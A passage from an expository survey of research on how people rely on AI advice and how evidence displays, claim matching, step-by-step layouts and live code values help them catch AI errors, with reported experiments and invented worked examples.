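A person can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses by comparing real people with an ideal decision maker. The ideal decision maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, and picks the answer more likely to be right. Only cases where the person and the AI disagree count towards the level of reliance, because agreement doesn't show whose answer the person followed.

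In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 60 and the person on 40. The person follows the AI 70 times, and it is right in 50 of those cases. The person keeps their own answer the other 30 times and is right in 20 of them.

| Who decides | Times they follow the AI | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
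| Real people | 70 | 70 |
| Ideal decision maker who has to follow the AI 70 times | 70 | 90 |
| Ideal decision maker with a free choice | 60 | 100 |

People could gain at most 40 right answers over always following the AI. Real people gain 10. They miss another 10 because they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision maker would, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The remaining 20 are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Reliance loss is therefore 25% of the possible gain, and discrimination loss is 50%.

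Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from Bansal's experiment, in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss. Telling such people to trust the AI less would therefore improve their decisions almost not at all, whereas helping them see which answers were wrong could improve them a lot.

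The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision maker knows. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated each case as unique, which in effect let the ideal decision maker know which answer was right. No real person could match that, so their estimate of the loss is an upper limit. They report that their conclusions held in a more cautious analysis that grouped similar cases.

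They also reanalysed two other experiments. In one, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision maker gained little from having both answers, so the experiment could hardly have found complementary performance. In the other, on predicting rearrest, some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. They had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This fits the mixed record of cognitive forcing functions.

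### Less overreliance without better decisions

An experiment with a language model shows that accuracy may change little when overreliance falls. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 crowd workers to answer two hard questions from the law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the test questions was supposed to be right half the time.

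A control group saw the ordinary advice with its explanation. The other groups saw one of three modified versions:

- The disclaimer version ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- The highlighted version marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The implicit version argued for an answer without stating it. For the jars, it left out the final step of the calculation.

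The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the test questions when it differed from their own.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow right advice less often. To measure appropriate reliance, Bo and colleagues divided the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio (p = 0.04), which is odd because it is a fixed sentence that doesn't help people check answers. With only two questions and several comparisons, the result could easily be due to chance,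 and the disclaimer did not improve the ratio on the jars. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears every time.

On the jars, none of the versions improved appropriate reliance. If any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as relying on it, the implicit version reduced reliance on unhelpful estimates from 85% to 57%, but also on helpful ones from 91% to 67%. Many participants may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort.

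None of the three versions significantly changed accuracy on either task. On the test questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have been right 62.1% of the time if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. A low h₀ is part of the reason, since people who rejected wrong advice on a question with five options often had no right answer of their own.

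These accuracy figures are not quite consistent. If the advice was right half the time, they imply that people's first answers matched it in at least 24% of cases, but Bo and colleagues report a match in only 13%. This makes it hard to compare the joint score with the AI's own accuracy. The finding that the versions did not differ does not depend on that comparison.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. It recommends measuring whether people recover from AI errors, instead of relying on how confident they are or how much they trust the AI.

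### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

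| Performance of people with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, where that was people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The joint result depended heavily on which of them was better. In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, one group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In the formula, such people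 probably have a lower o and a higher h₀.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on these features and more on how people and AI divide the work. But their analysis compared studies with and without explanations, and didn't distinguish between kinds of explanation. An average across mostly uncheckable explanations is weak evidence about ones that people can check, such as a drawn path or a quoted passage. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the factors in the analysis explained only part of that variation.

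Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, isolated the effect of explanations more directly by comparing people who saw explained advice with people who saw the same kind of advice unexplained. The comparison covered 33 studies and 7,706 participants. Explanations improved accuracy by a g of 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), which would be about one percentage point if people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk.

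Haag found no significant difference between feature weights, similar examples and counterfactuals, which show what change in the input would have changed the AI's output. This is consistent with the view that the type of explanation matters less than whether it suits the task. But Haag did not sort explanations by how easily people could use them to check an answer, so the result can't confirm that checkability is what matters.

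Feedback may be one reason the studies differ. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Vaccaro's data in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and it was based on only 24 effect sizes.

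Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, since someone who sees the AI's mistakes can learn which explanations tend to accompany them. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Bansal's participants, for example, received feedback but also worked with an AI no more accurate than they were. The direction of the results did stay the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with each of Vaccaro's other factors included. In practice, feedback is often late or missing. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail, for example, never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

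### Time as part of performance

These effect sizes are mostly for accuracy, but people often use AI to save time. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to solve a problem alone and 2 minutes to check the AI's answer. They accept every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they solve the problem from scratch with 70% accuracy. The table shows invented results for 100 problems.

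| | Right answers | Person's time | Time per right answer gained over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 1,000 minutes | n/a |
| AI alone, 80% accurate | 80 | 0 minutes | n/a |
| Person checks the 80% AI | 91.2 | 360 minutes | 32 minutes |
| AI alone, 98% accurate | 98 | 0 minutes | n/a |
| Person checks the 98% AI | 99.1 | 216 minutes | 193 minutes |

Checking the AI's answers produces more right answers than working alone and takes far less time. Compared with using the AI's answers unchecked, checking takes a lot of time for each additional right answer, and much more with the stronger system. Spending over three hours to get one more right answer may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a restaurant recommendation.

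Checking can even take longer than doing the whole task alone. It saves time only if

time to check < (1 − share of answers rejected) × time to solve

With the 80% system, the person rejects 16% of answers, so a check has to take less than 8.4 minutes. Checking a long written argument could take longer than that, particularly if the reader has to redo each step to see whether it is sound.

Explanations can also take up time without improving accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and people's response times became longer and more variable. In Bo's experiment, the implicit version would have looked successful if only overreliance had been measured, but participants who saw it spent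 nearly twice as long on the jar advice, relative to their time on the initial question, as the control group did.

A person can save time by checking only the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the 98% system makes four fifths of its errors in the fifth of its answers it is least confident about. Its accuracy on those answers is then 92%. Someone who checks only these has 20 answers to check instead of 100, and can reject up to 16% of the correct ones among them, instead of 3.8%, before doing worse than the AI. But this works only if the system's confidence indicates where its errors are. There is little direct evidence on such arrangements. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided subtasks between people and AI in advance, and the average result was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to rule out a loss.

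## Sources and evidence for factual answers

A reader can check many factual answers by looking them up. How long this takes depends on how much of the work the AI has already done, because even a short lookup can have four steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Find a passage that bears on each claim.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.
4. Judge whether the source deserves trust.

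Suppose the traveller's assistant answers, "You can cancel until the day before departure for a fee of £10." This answer makes separate claims about whether cancellation is possible, the deadline and the fee. The fare conditions might confirm the first two but contradict the fee. A ticket reseller's website might confirm all three but be out of date.

The common ways of showing evidence make different steps easier.

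| Shown with the answer | Splitting the answer | Finding the passage | Judging support | Judging the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (a link to a document) | Left to the reader | Easier, with one document to search | Left to the reader | Easier, because the source has a name |
| Quotation | Left to the reader | Done, if the quotation is genuine | Easier, but without the surrounding text | Left to the reader, and harder if the source has no name |
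| Highlighted span in the source | Left to the reader | Done | Easier, with the surrounding text in view | Easier, because the document is open |
| Claim-by-claim table | Done, if it lists every claim | Done for each listed claim | Easier, because each comparison is short | Left to the reader |

An AI can also judge whether the sources support an answer, but the reader then has to check that judgment or trust it. If an answer comes from a table or database, the AI can link each figure in its text to the cell that holds it, so the reader only has to compare two numbers and confirm that the cell is the right one.

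### A real source that does not support the answer

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an answer that misreports a real source. The researchers asked ChatGPT to use passages from Wikipedia to argue that the baseball manager Joe Torre led the New York Yankees to four World Series titles and ranks third in Major League Baseball history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT wrote that, according to Wikipedia, Torre ranks third, but he actually ranks fifth.

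| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Torre managed the New York Yankees | True |
| The team won four World Series under him | True |
| He won 2,326 games as a manager | True |
| He ranks third in the number of wins | False, he ranks fifth |

Torre's Wikipedia article supports three of the four claims in ChatGPT's answer, so a reader who followed a link to it and checked one claim at random would find support three times out of four. The link would look like good support for the whole answer, because the article exists, is about the right person and comes from a source that many people trust. A reader who searched the page for "2,326" would probably find the right sentence, but would still have to notice that it says "fifth" where ChatGPT's paraphrase says "third". A direct quotation of the sentence would have shown the word "fifth" to the participants who believed the paraphrase.

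### Links that most people do not open

Chatbots often support an answer with an explanation, links to sources or both. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these separately and together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each participant saw both right and wrong answers presented alone, with an explanation, with three links, and with an explanation and links. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open them but could not search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether an answer was right.

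The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
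| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

The first two differences are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but they reduced agreement with wrong answers much less when an explanation accompanied them. Even with links alone, people got only 53% of the questions right, barely more than the 50% they would have scored by copying Theta every time.

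The links did not help more partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so more careful people may have done so more often, which would exaggerate the benefit. Opening a link also increased the time spent on a question from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes. People who looked at a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, perhaps because the link led to a whole page and they had to find the relevant passage themselves.

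A source can expose an error that the answer does not mention, as happened in an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which 16 people used ChatGPT freely. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled from square to square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted the answer at first but found the mistake after checking the sources.

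Readers could spot some errors without any source. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. The contradictions occurred by chance and in only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain part of this difference.

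### Passages compared with explanations

An AI can show readers the relevant passages so that they don't have to search for them. Si and colleagues compared this with written explanations in an earlier, smaller experiment. They asked 80 crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge whether claims were true or false. Each person judged 20 claims, which other people had written to be misleading. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation with a verdict from ChatGPT, both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it. ChatGPT based all its explanations on the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

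| Shown with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | about 69% |

The last two overall figures are estimates from the other columns. No group scored above 78%, which is what people would have scored by always following ChatGPT's verdict.

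People were about as accurate overall with explanations as with Wikipedia paragraphs, but they took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with paragraphs. They were faster with explanations largely because they followed the explanation's verdict, and when it was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen no evidence. Many said that an explanation seemed convincing because it quoted from the Wikipedia paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

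People who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were correct less often than people who saw only the paragraphs (43% versus 54%). They were correct more often than people who saw only the explanation (35%). With 16 people per group, both differences could be due to chance. The experiment gives little reason to think that evidence cancels the effect of a wrong verdict shown next to it.

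Seeing arguments both for and against a claim reduced people's overreliance, but made them less accurate when ChatGPT's single verdict was right. Palod's two-sided explanations similarly made people more cautious. Participants most often decided by judging which side was more convincing. Sometimes the weaker argument contained an obvious mistake. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. In arguing against it, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as proof of a second visit, and said that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim. But in the Torre case, both arguments were fluent and cited Wikipedia, and readers could not tell which was right without seeing the article.

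Missing evidence also limited what people could check. The ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed to judge about 82% of the claims. When some evidence was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people given the paragraphs also did worse.

### How much time a few passages save

Ten paragraphs come to nearly 1,900 words, a lot to read for one fact. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a shorter selection. Their 162 participants checked details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were plausible errors that the researchers had asked a language model to invent, such as a 35% rise in breeding success in place of the article's figures.

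One group of 54 people could search the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the answer. The third had an AI's explanation and no article. The table shows the results, with acceptance rates calculated from the published averages.

| Shown with the answer | Time per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
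|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | about 91% | about 26% | about 65 points |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | about 84% | about 19% | about 65 points |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | about 98% | about 60% | about 39 points |

People given three paragraphs told right answers from wrong ones as well as people given the full article did, and took 28% less time. They were also more suspicious of the answers, probably because three paragraphs do not always contain the evidence for a correct answer. People given explanations were the fastest, but they accepted most of the wrong answers. The groups differed significantly in how readily they accepted answers, but not in overall accuracy (p = 0.08).

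If the AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, those with explanations would judge about 95% of answers correctly, compared with 90% for those with the article and 84% for those with the paragraphs. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also be correct 95% of the time.

The explanations in this experiment were unusually misleading. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer and say whether it thought it was correct. In fact, they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes still pointed out that the answer was wrong. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped more. Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the paragraphs or articles, but they trusted the original answers more.

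### Evidence in the same window

Kim's participants had to leave the page to read a source, and few did. In *Show me the evidence*, the evidence was one click away in the same window, and all but 3 of the 208 participants opened it at least once. Almost two thirds opened both available documents for every claim.

Each participant saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

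| Shown with the verdict and evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further explanation | 73% | 36% | 37 points | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points | 57% |
| Explanation of the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points | 55% |

Neither explanation significantly changed how often people followed the AI's verdicts, right or wrong. In Kim's experiment, by contrast, explanations raised agreement even when there were links. One reason may be that the explanations here quoted the evidence, so people could compare the two at once. Some participants wrote that they noticed errors in the AI's logic this way, or trusted it less when its verdict contradicted the documents. People who had an explanation were also less likely to open all the evidence.

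The experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped, because everyone had it. The rates for wrong verdicts are far lower than in Kim's study, but the tasks also differed. Someone who was unsure could choose more research without finding the right answer. The researchers had picked this wording to make people evaluate the AI. In a pilot that asked only whether the claims were true, several people read the documents and ignored the AI. This is a sensible way to answer, but it suggests the verdict may have saved them little work.

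Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this experiment, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how sensible it seems to people) from its utility (whether it helps them do what they are trying to do). People in the experiment rated both explanations more helpful than the restatement of the verdict, but neither explanation improved their use of the AI's verdicts.

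### Matching answers to papers claim by claim

A long answer about scientific papers may combine claims from several pages, so a link or quotation for each sentence can leave a lot unchecked. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits both the papers and the AI's answer into short claims and matches them. It shows which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they do not, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. Showing omissions is unusual, because ordinary citations can support only what an answer includes.

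The researchers asked 26 staff at a research organisation to question an AI about the source papers for two AI-written texts, then edit the texts. Each person used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface let them click a highlighted sentence in an answer to see its source text.

People trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they did not edit the AI's text significantly more, and they felt no more or less confident in their final versions. They liked the detailed breakdown in principle but found that it cluttered the screen. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people kept the AI's text to avoid a mentally tiring task. This suggests that people lowered their estimate of p, the chance that the AI was right, but still did not think checking was worth the effort.

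The researchers measured reliance by counting how many characters a participant would have to add, delete or replace to turn the AI's text into the edited version. This count does not show whether the participant corrected errors, changed the style or introduced mistakes. Someone who checked a good paragraph and left it alone would appear to rely on the AI as much as someone who never read it.

Splitting and matching claims also adds steps that can go wrong. PaperTrail uses a language model to match claims, and it flags evidence in the answer as unsupported if its wording is not similar enough to anything in the papers. The sentences "Torre ranks third with 2,326 wins" and "Torre ranks fifth with 2,326 wins" are so similar that such a check would probably miss the error. Readers therefore need to see both texts, not just a mark indicating a match. PaperTrail also took about 90 seconds to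 respond to each question, far longer than Irons's participants needed to check a short answer against a whole article.

### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when people check only the answers the AI is least sure about. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, with expert labels showing which were accurate.

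The team built an AI that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict, which was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Crowd workers then judged the same sentences using their own web searches.

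| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| Majority vote of about five people | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |
| People for the 280 sentences, AI for the rest | 89.3% correct | 71.3% correct |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences that were hardest for it, so dividing the work produced complementary performance. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% limit from those that worked best on the same sentences.

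It also took a lot of time. People made about 25 judgements an hour, so five or six judgements on each of the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours. This work produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, or one more for every two hours of work.

Jain and colleagues then tested ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%. The AI did the searching, but people still had to judge the evidence themselves, as Si's participants did when they saw paragraphs without a verdict.

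As the crowd workers became more experienced, the search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and displays that pushed them towards a verdict reduced it. A display that helps beginners may therefore need retesting after people have used it for a while.

### Quotations that leave something out

An accurate quotation can still mislead. One claim in *Show me the evidence* was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. It came from a meme that attributed the statement to a professor. The original passage said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but the meme left out the second half, which said that one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

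The AI in the experiment made a similar mistake with the evidence against this claim. According to one document's headline, a professor had *not* said that a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in building it. In explaining its certainty, the AI cited the whole headline as evidence against the claim. It then cited only the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as evidence for it. A reader who saw only that second quotation would think the document said the opposite.

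To catch this, a reader needs the text around the quotation. Highlighting the quotation in the original document lets the reader see that text, but in a long document the missing qualification may be several pages away. The researchers thought their participants were fairly alert to quotations taken out of context, but doubted they would remain so with longer or more complex evidence.

Readers also need to know where a passage comes from. The researchers hid the sources' names so that participants' opinions of them would not affect the results, and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to judge the sources by their format, language and especially use of statistics. One wrote that they sided with the AI when the evidence had numbers "from respectable sources", though nothing on the screen showed whether the sources were respectable.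 A fabricated statistic might therefore make a false passage more convincing.

### Claims that no single passage settles

Irons and colleagues found that people had more difficulty with answers that summarised or listed several things, such as all the threats to an animal, than with a single fact such as a location. For single facts, the type of support did not clearly affect accuracy. For summaries and lists, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI's explanation. They were also more accurate than people with three paragraphs, but not significantly so after statistical correction (p = 0.08). A paragraph can confirm one item in a list without showing that the other items are right or that the list is complete.

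Claims with "only", "never" or "most" raise the same problem. A passage about Voyager 2's visit to Neptune shows that at least one spacecraft has been there, but not that no other has. A reader could find a source that says Voyager 2 is the only one, but would then depend on that source being right and up to date. To verify the claim independently, the reader would need a complete record of missions.

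Claims about how many times something happened are also hard to check from passages. Participants in Si's study judged the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT's response listed nine tours and described eleven as unsupported by the evidence. One participant had found only a couple of tours in the paragraphs but still judged the claim true. If all nine tours took place, the list proves that there were at least nine, but it doesn't rule out two more. To settle the number, a reader would need a list of tours and a good reason to believe it was complete.

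## Steps, tests and proofs for reasoning and code

To verify the answer to a new arithmetic problem or a newly written program, a reader has to check the reasoning itself, because no existing passage can confirm that either is correct. A single wrong step can make the result wrong. A designer can make checking easier by separating the steps, showing the values each step uses, letting the reader run the solution, or putting it into a form that a machine can check.

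### One planted error, shown two ways

In an invented problem, twelve people travel together, three of them children. An adult ticket costs £45 and a child's ticket half as much. The railway adds a booking fee of £2 per ticket. The group should pay £496.50, but an AI gives this solution:

"The nine adults pay £405 and the three children pay £67.50. Booking fees of £18 bring the total to £490.50."

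The sentences sound sensible and the sum adds up, so the reader has to work out where the £18 came from to find the mistake. The table shows the same solution as linked steps.

| Step | Values used | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of adults | 12 people, 3 children (question) | 12 − 3 | 9 |
| 2. Adult fares | 9 (step 1), £45 (question) | 9 × 45 | £405 |
| 3. Child fares | 3 children, half of £45 (question) | 3 × 22.50 | £67.50 |
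| 4. Booking fees | 9 (step 1), £2 per ticket (question) | 9 × 2 | £18 |
| 5. Total | Results of steps 2, 3 and 4 | 405 + 67.50 + 18 | £490.50 |

Step 4 uses the number of adults, although the fee also applies to children's tickets. The reader can see this without redoing any arithmetic. A calculator would not reveal the error, because 9 × 2 is 18. Software can check the calculations, but someone still has to compare the values with the question.

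The table helps less with omissions. If the AI had forgotten the booking fees, every remaining row would be correct, and the reader would have to notice that no row used the £2.

### An experiment with four layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether layouts of this kind help people find errors. They used primary-school word problems from GSM8K, with solutions of four to seven steps. Their 125 participants were undergraduates at two American universities, and each saw solutions in one of four formats:

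- Standard text gave the reasoning as ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth.
- The program view turned each step into a line of simplified code and displayed the current value of each variable.
- The graph drew the values as boxes and the operations as links between them.

The three interactive formats also kept the question in view, listed its key values and gave each variable its own colour.

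Each participant judged ten solutions with no time limit. One was correct, and the others each contained a different kind of planted error: a calculation slip, a miscount, a wrong value from the question, a contradiction, a missing step, invented information, a wrong unit conversion, a wrong operation or a wrong formula. Participants who thought a solution was wrong also had to say which step contained the error.

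| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program view | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with standard text, on both measures of accuracy. Their accuracy in judging solutions did not differ significantly among the interactive formats, so the graph's lead may be due to chance. No pairwise difference in time was significant either. The paper gives the same overall test result (H(3) = 13.12, p = 0.004) for both accuracy measures and for time. Three measures are very unlikely to produce identical statistics, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors.

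The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Even someone who rejected 85% of solutions at random would have scored 78%. A format could therefore have raised the score just by making people more suspicious.

The second column is better evidence that the interactive formats helped people check, because people can suspect an error without knowing which step is wrong. But each participant saw only one correct solution, so there were about 31 judgements of correct solutions per format, too few to measure false alarms precisely.

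The problems were also easy for undergraduates, who might have solved many of them in about the time they spent checking. Nobody worked on the problems without an AI solution, so the experiment can't show whether checking saved any work.

### Why layout helped here

Zhu and colleagues had language models rate restyled justifications and found no consistent gain. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their contrasting results.

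One factor is whether the rater is a person or a language model. Colours and links save a person from searching a paragraph for what a number stood for, but they don't save a language model that effort.

Interaction may also have helped, since Zhou's participants could go through a solution at their own pace and return to a doubtful step. But all three interactive formats combined these controls with the coloured values and the summary, so the experiment can't show how much the controls contributed.

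The information an explanation shows may matter more than its style. Zhu's restyling kept the substance of each justification, whereas Zhou's interactive formats put the values from the question next to the steps that used them. In the ticket example, a list that includes "12 tickets" would make the 9 in step 4 stand out. Zhu's scores for mathematics did rise when the rewritten justification added doubts based on a comparison with other solutions.

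The errors and the scoring also differed. Zhou's team planted errors in otherwise orderly solutions, while Zhu's models made their own mistakes. Zhu's scoring gave right and wrong answers equal weight, so being suspicious did not raise scores as it did in Zhou's study. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same solutions and include a static page with the same summary and links as the interactive one.

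### Watching a program run

A reader can test a program by running it, but this takes work too. They have to choose an input, add commands to print the values they want to see, and match each printed value to a line of code. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested an editor that removes most of this work by displaying the values from each line beside the code and updating them after every edit.

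The 17 participants were mostly students. Eight had the live display, and nine had an ordinary editor where they could run the code and print values themselves. Everyone had two main tasks, with ten minutes and five AI-written suggestions for each.

The first task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string and, if several pairs tied, to return the alphabetically first. In "banana", "an" and "na" both occur twice, so the correct answer is "an". A program that returns the last of the tied pairs gives "na", which might not look suspicious on its own, but a live display of the counts (ba 1, an 2, na 2) shows the tie. None of the five suggestions for this task was right. The second task was to fill gaps in a table of data about dogs and calculate some statistics, and two of the five suggestions were right.

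| | Live values (8 people) | Ordinary editor (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong code on the letter-pair task | 0 | 3 |
| Ran out of time before judging the suggestions on the dog-data task | 0 | 3 |

Both differences favour live values, but with so few people neither was significant (p = 0.206 for each). Ferdowsi and colleagues count the three people who ran out of time as underrelying on the AI. But those three never reached a verdict, so the study provides little evidence about whether live values prevent people from rejecting code that works.

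Live values had no clear effect on time. The median participant with live values was 35 seconds faster on the dog data but nearly four minutes slower on the letter pairs, partly because some people in the other group accepted wrong code and stopped early. Excluding those people, the group with live values was 10 seconds faster.

How people found the tie is more informative than the totals. Five of the eight people with live values noticed it from the intermediate values. In the other group, one of the three who missed it never ran the code. Another relied partly on a comment in a suggestion that wrongly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically. The comment was a persuasive explanation, and live values would have let the reader check it.

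Seeing the values isn't always enough to check a result, because the reader also has to know what they should have been. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study in which people successfully checked results by looking at the data, and another in which looking at the data made people overconfident in wrong results.

### Tests that settle what the user wants

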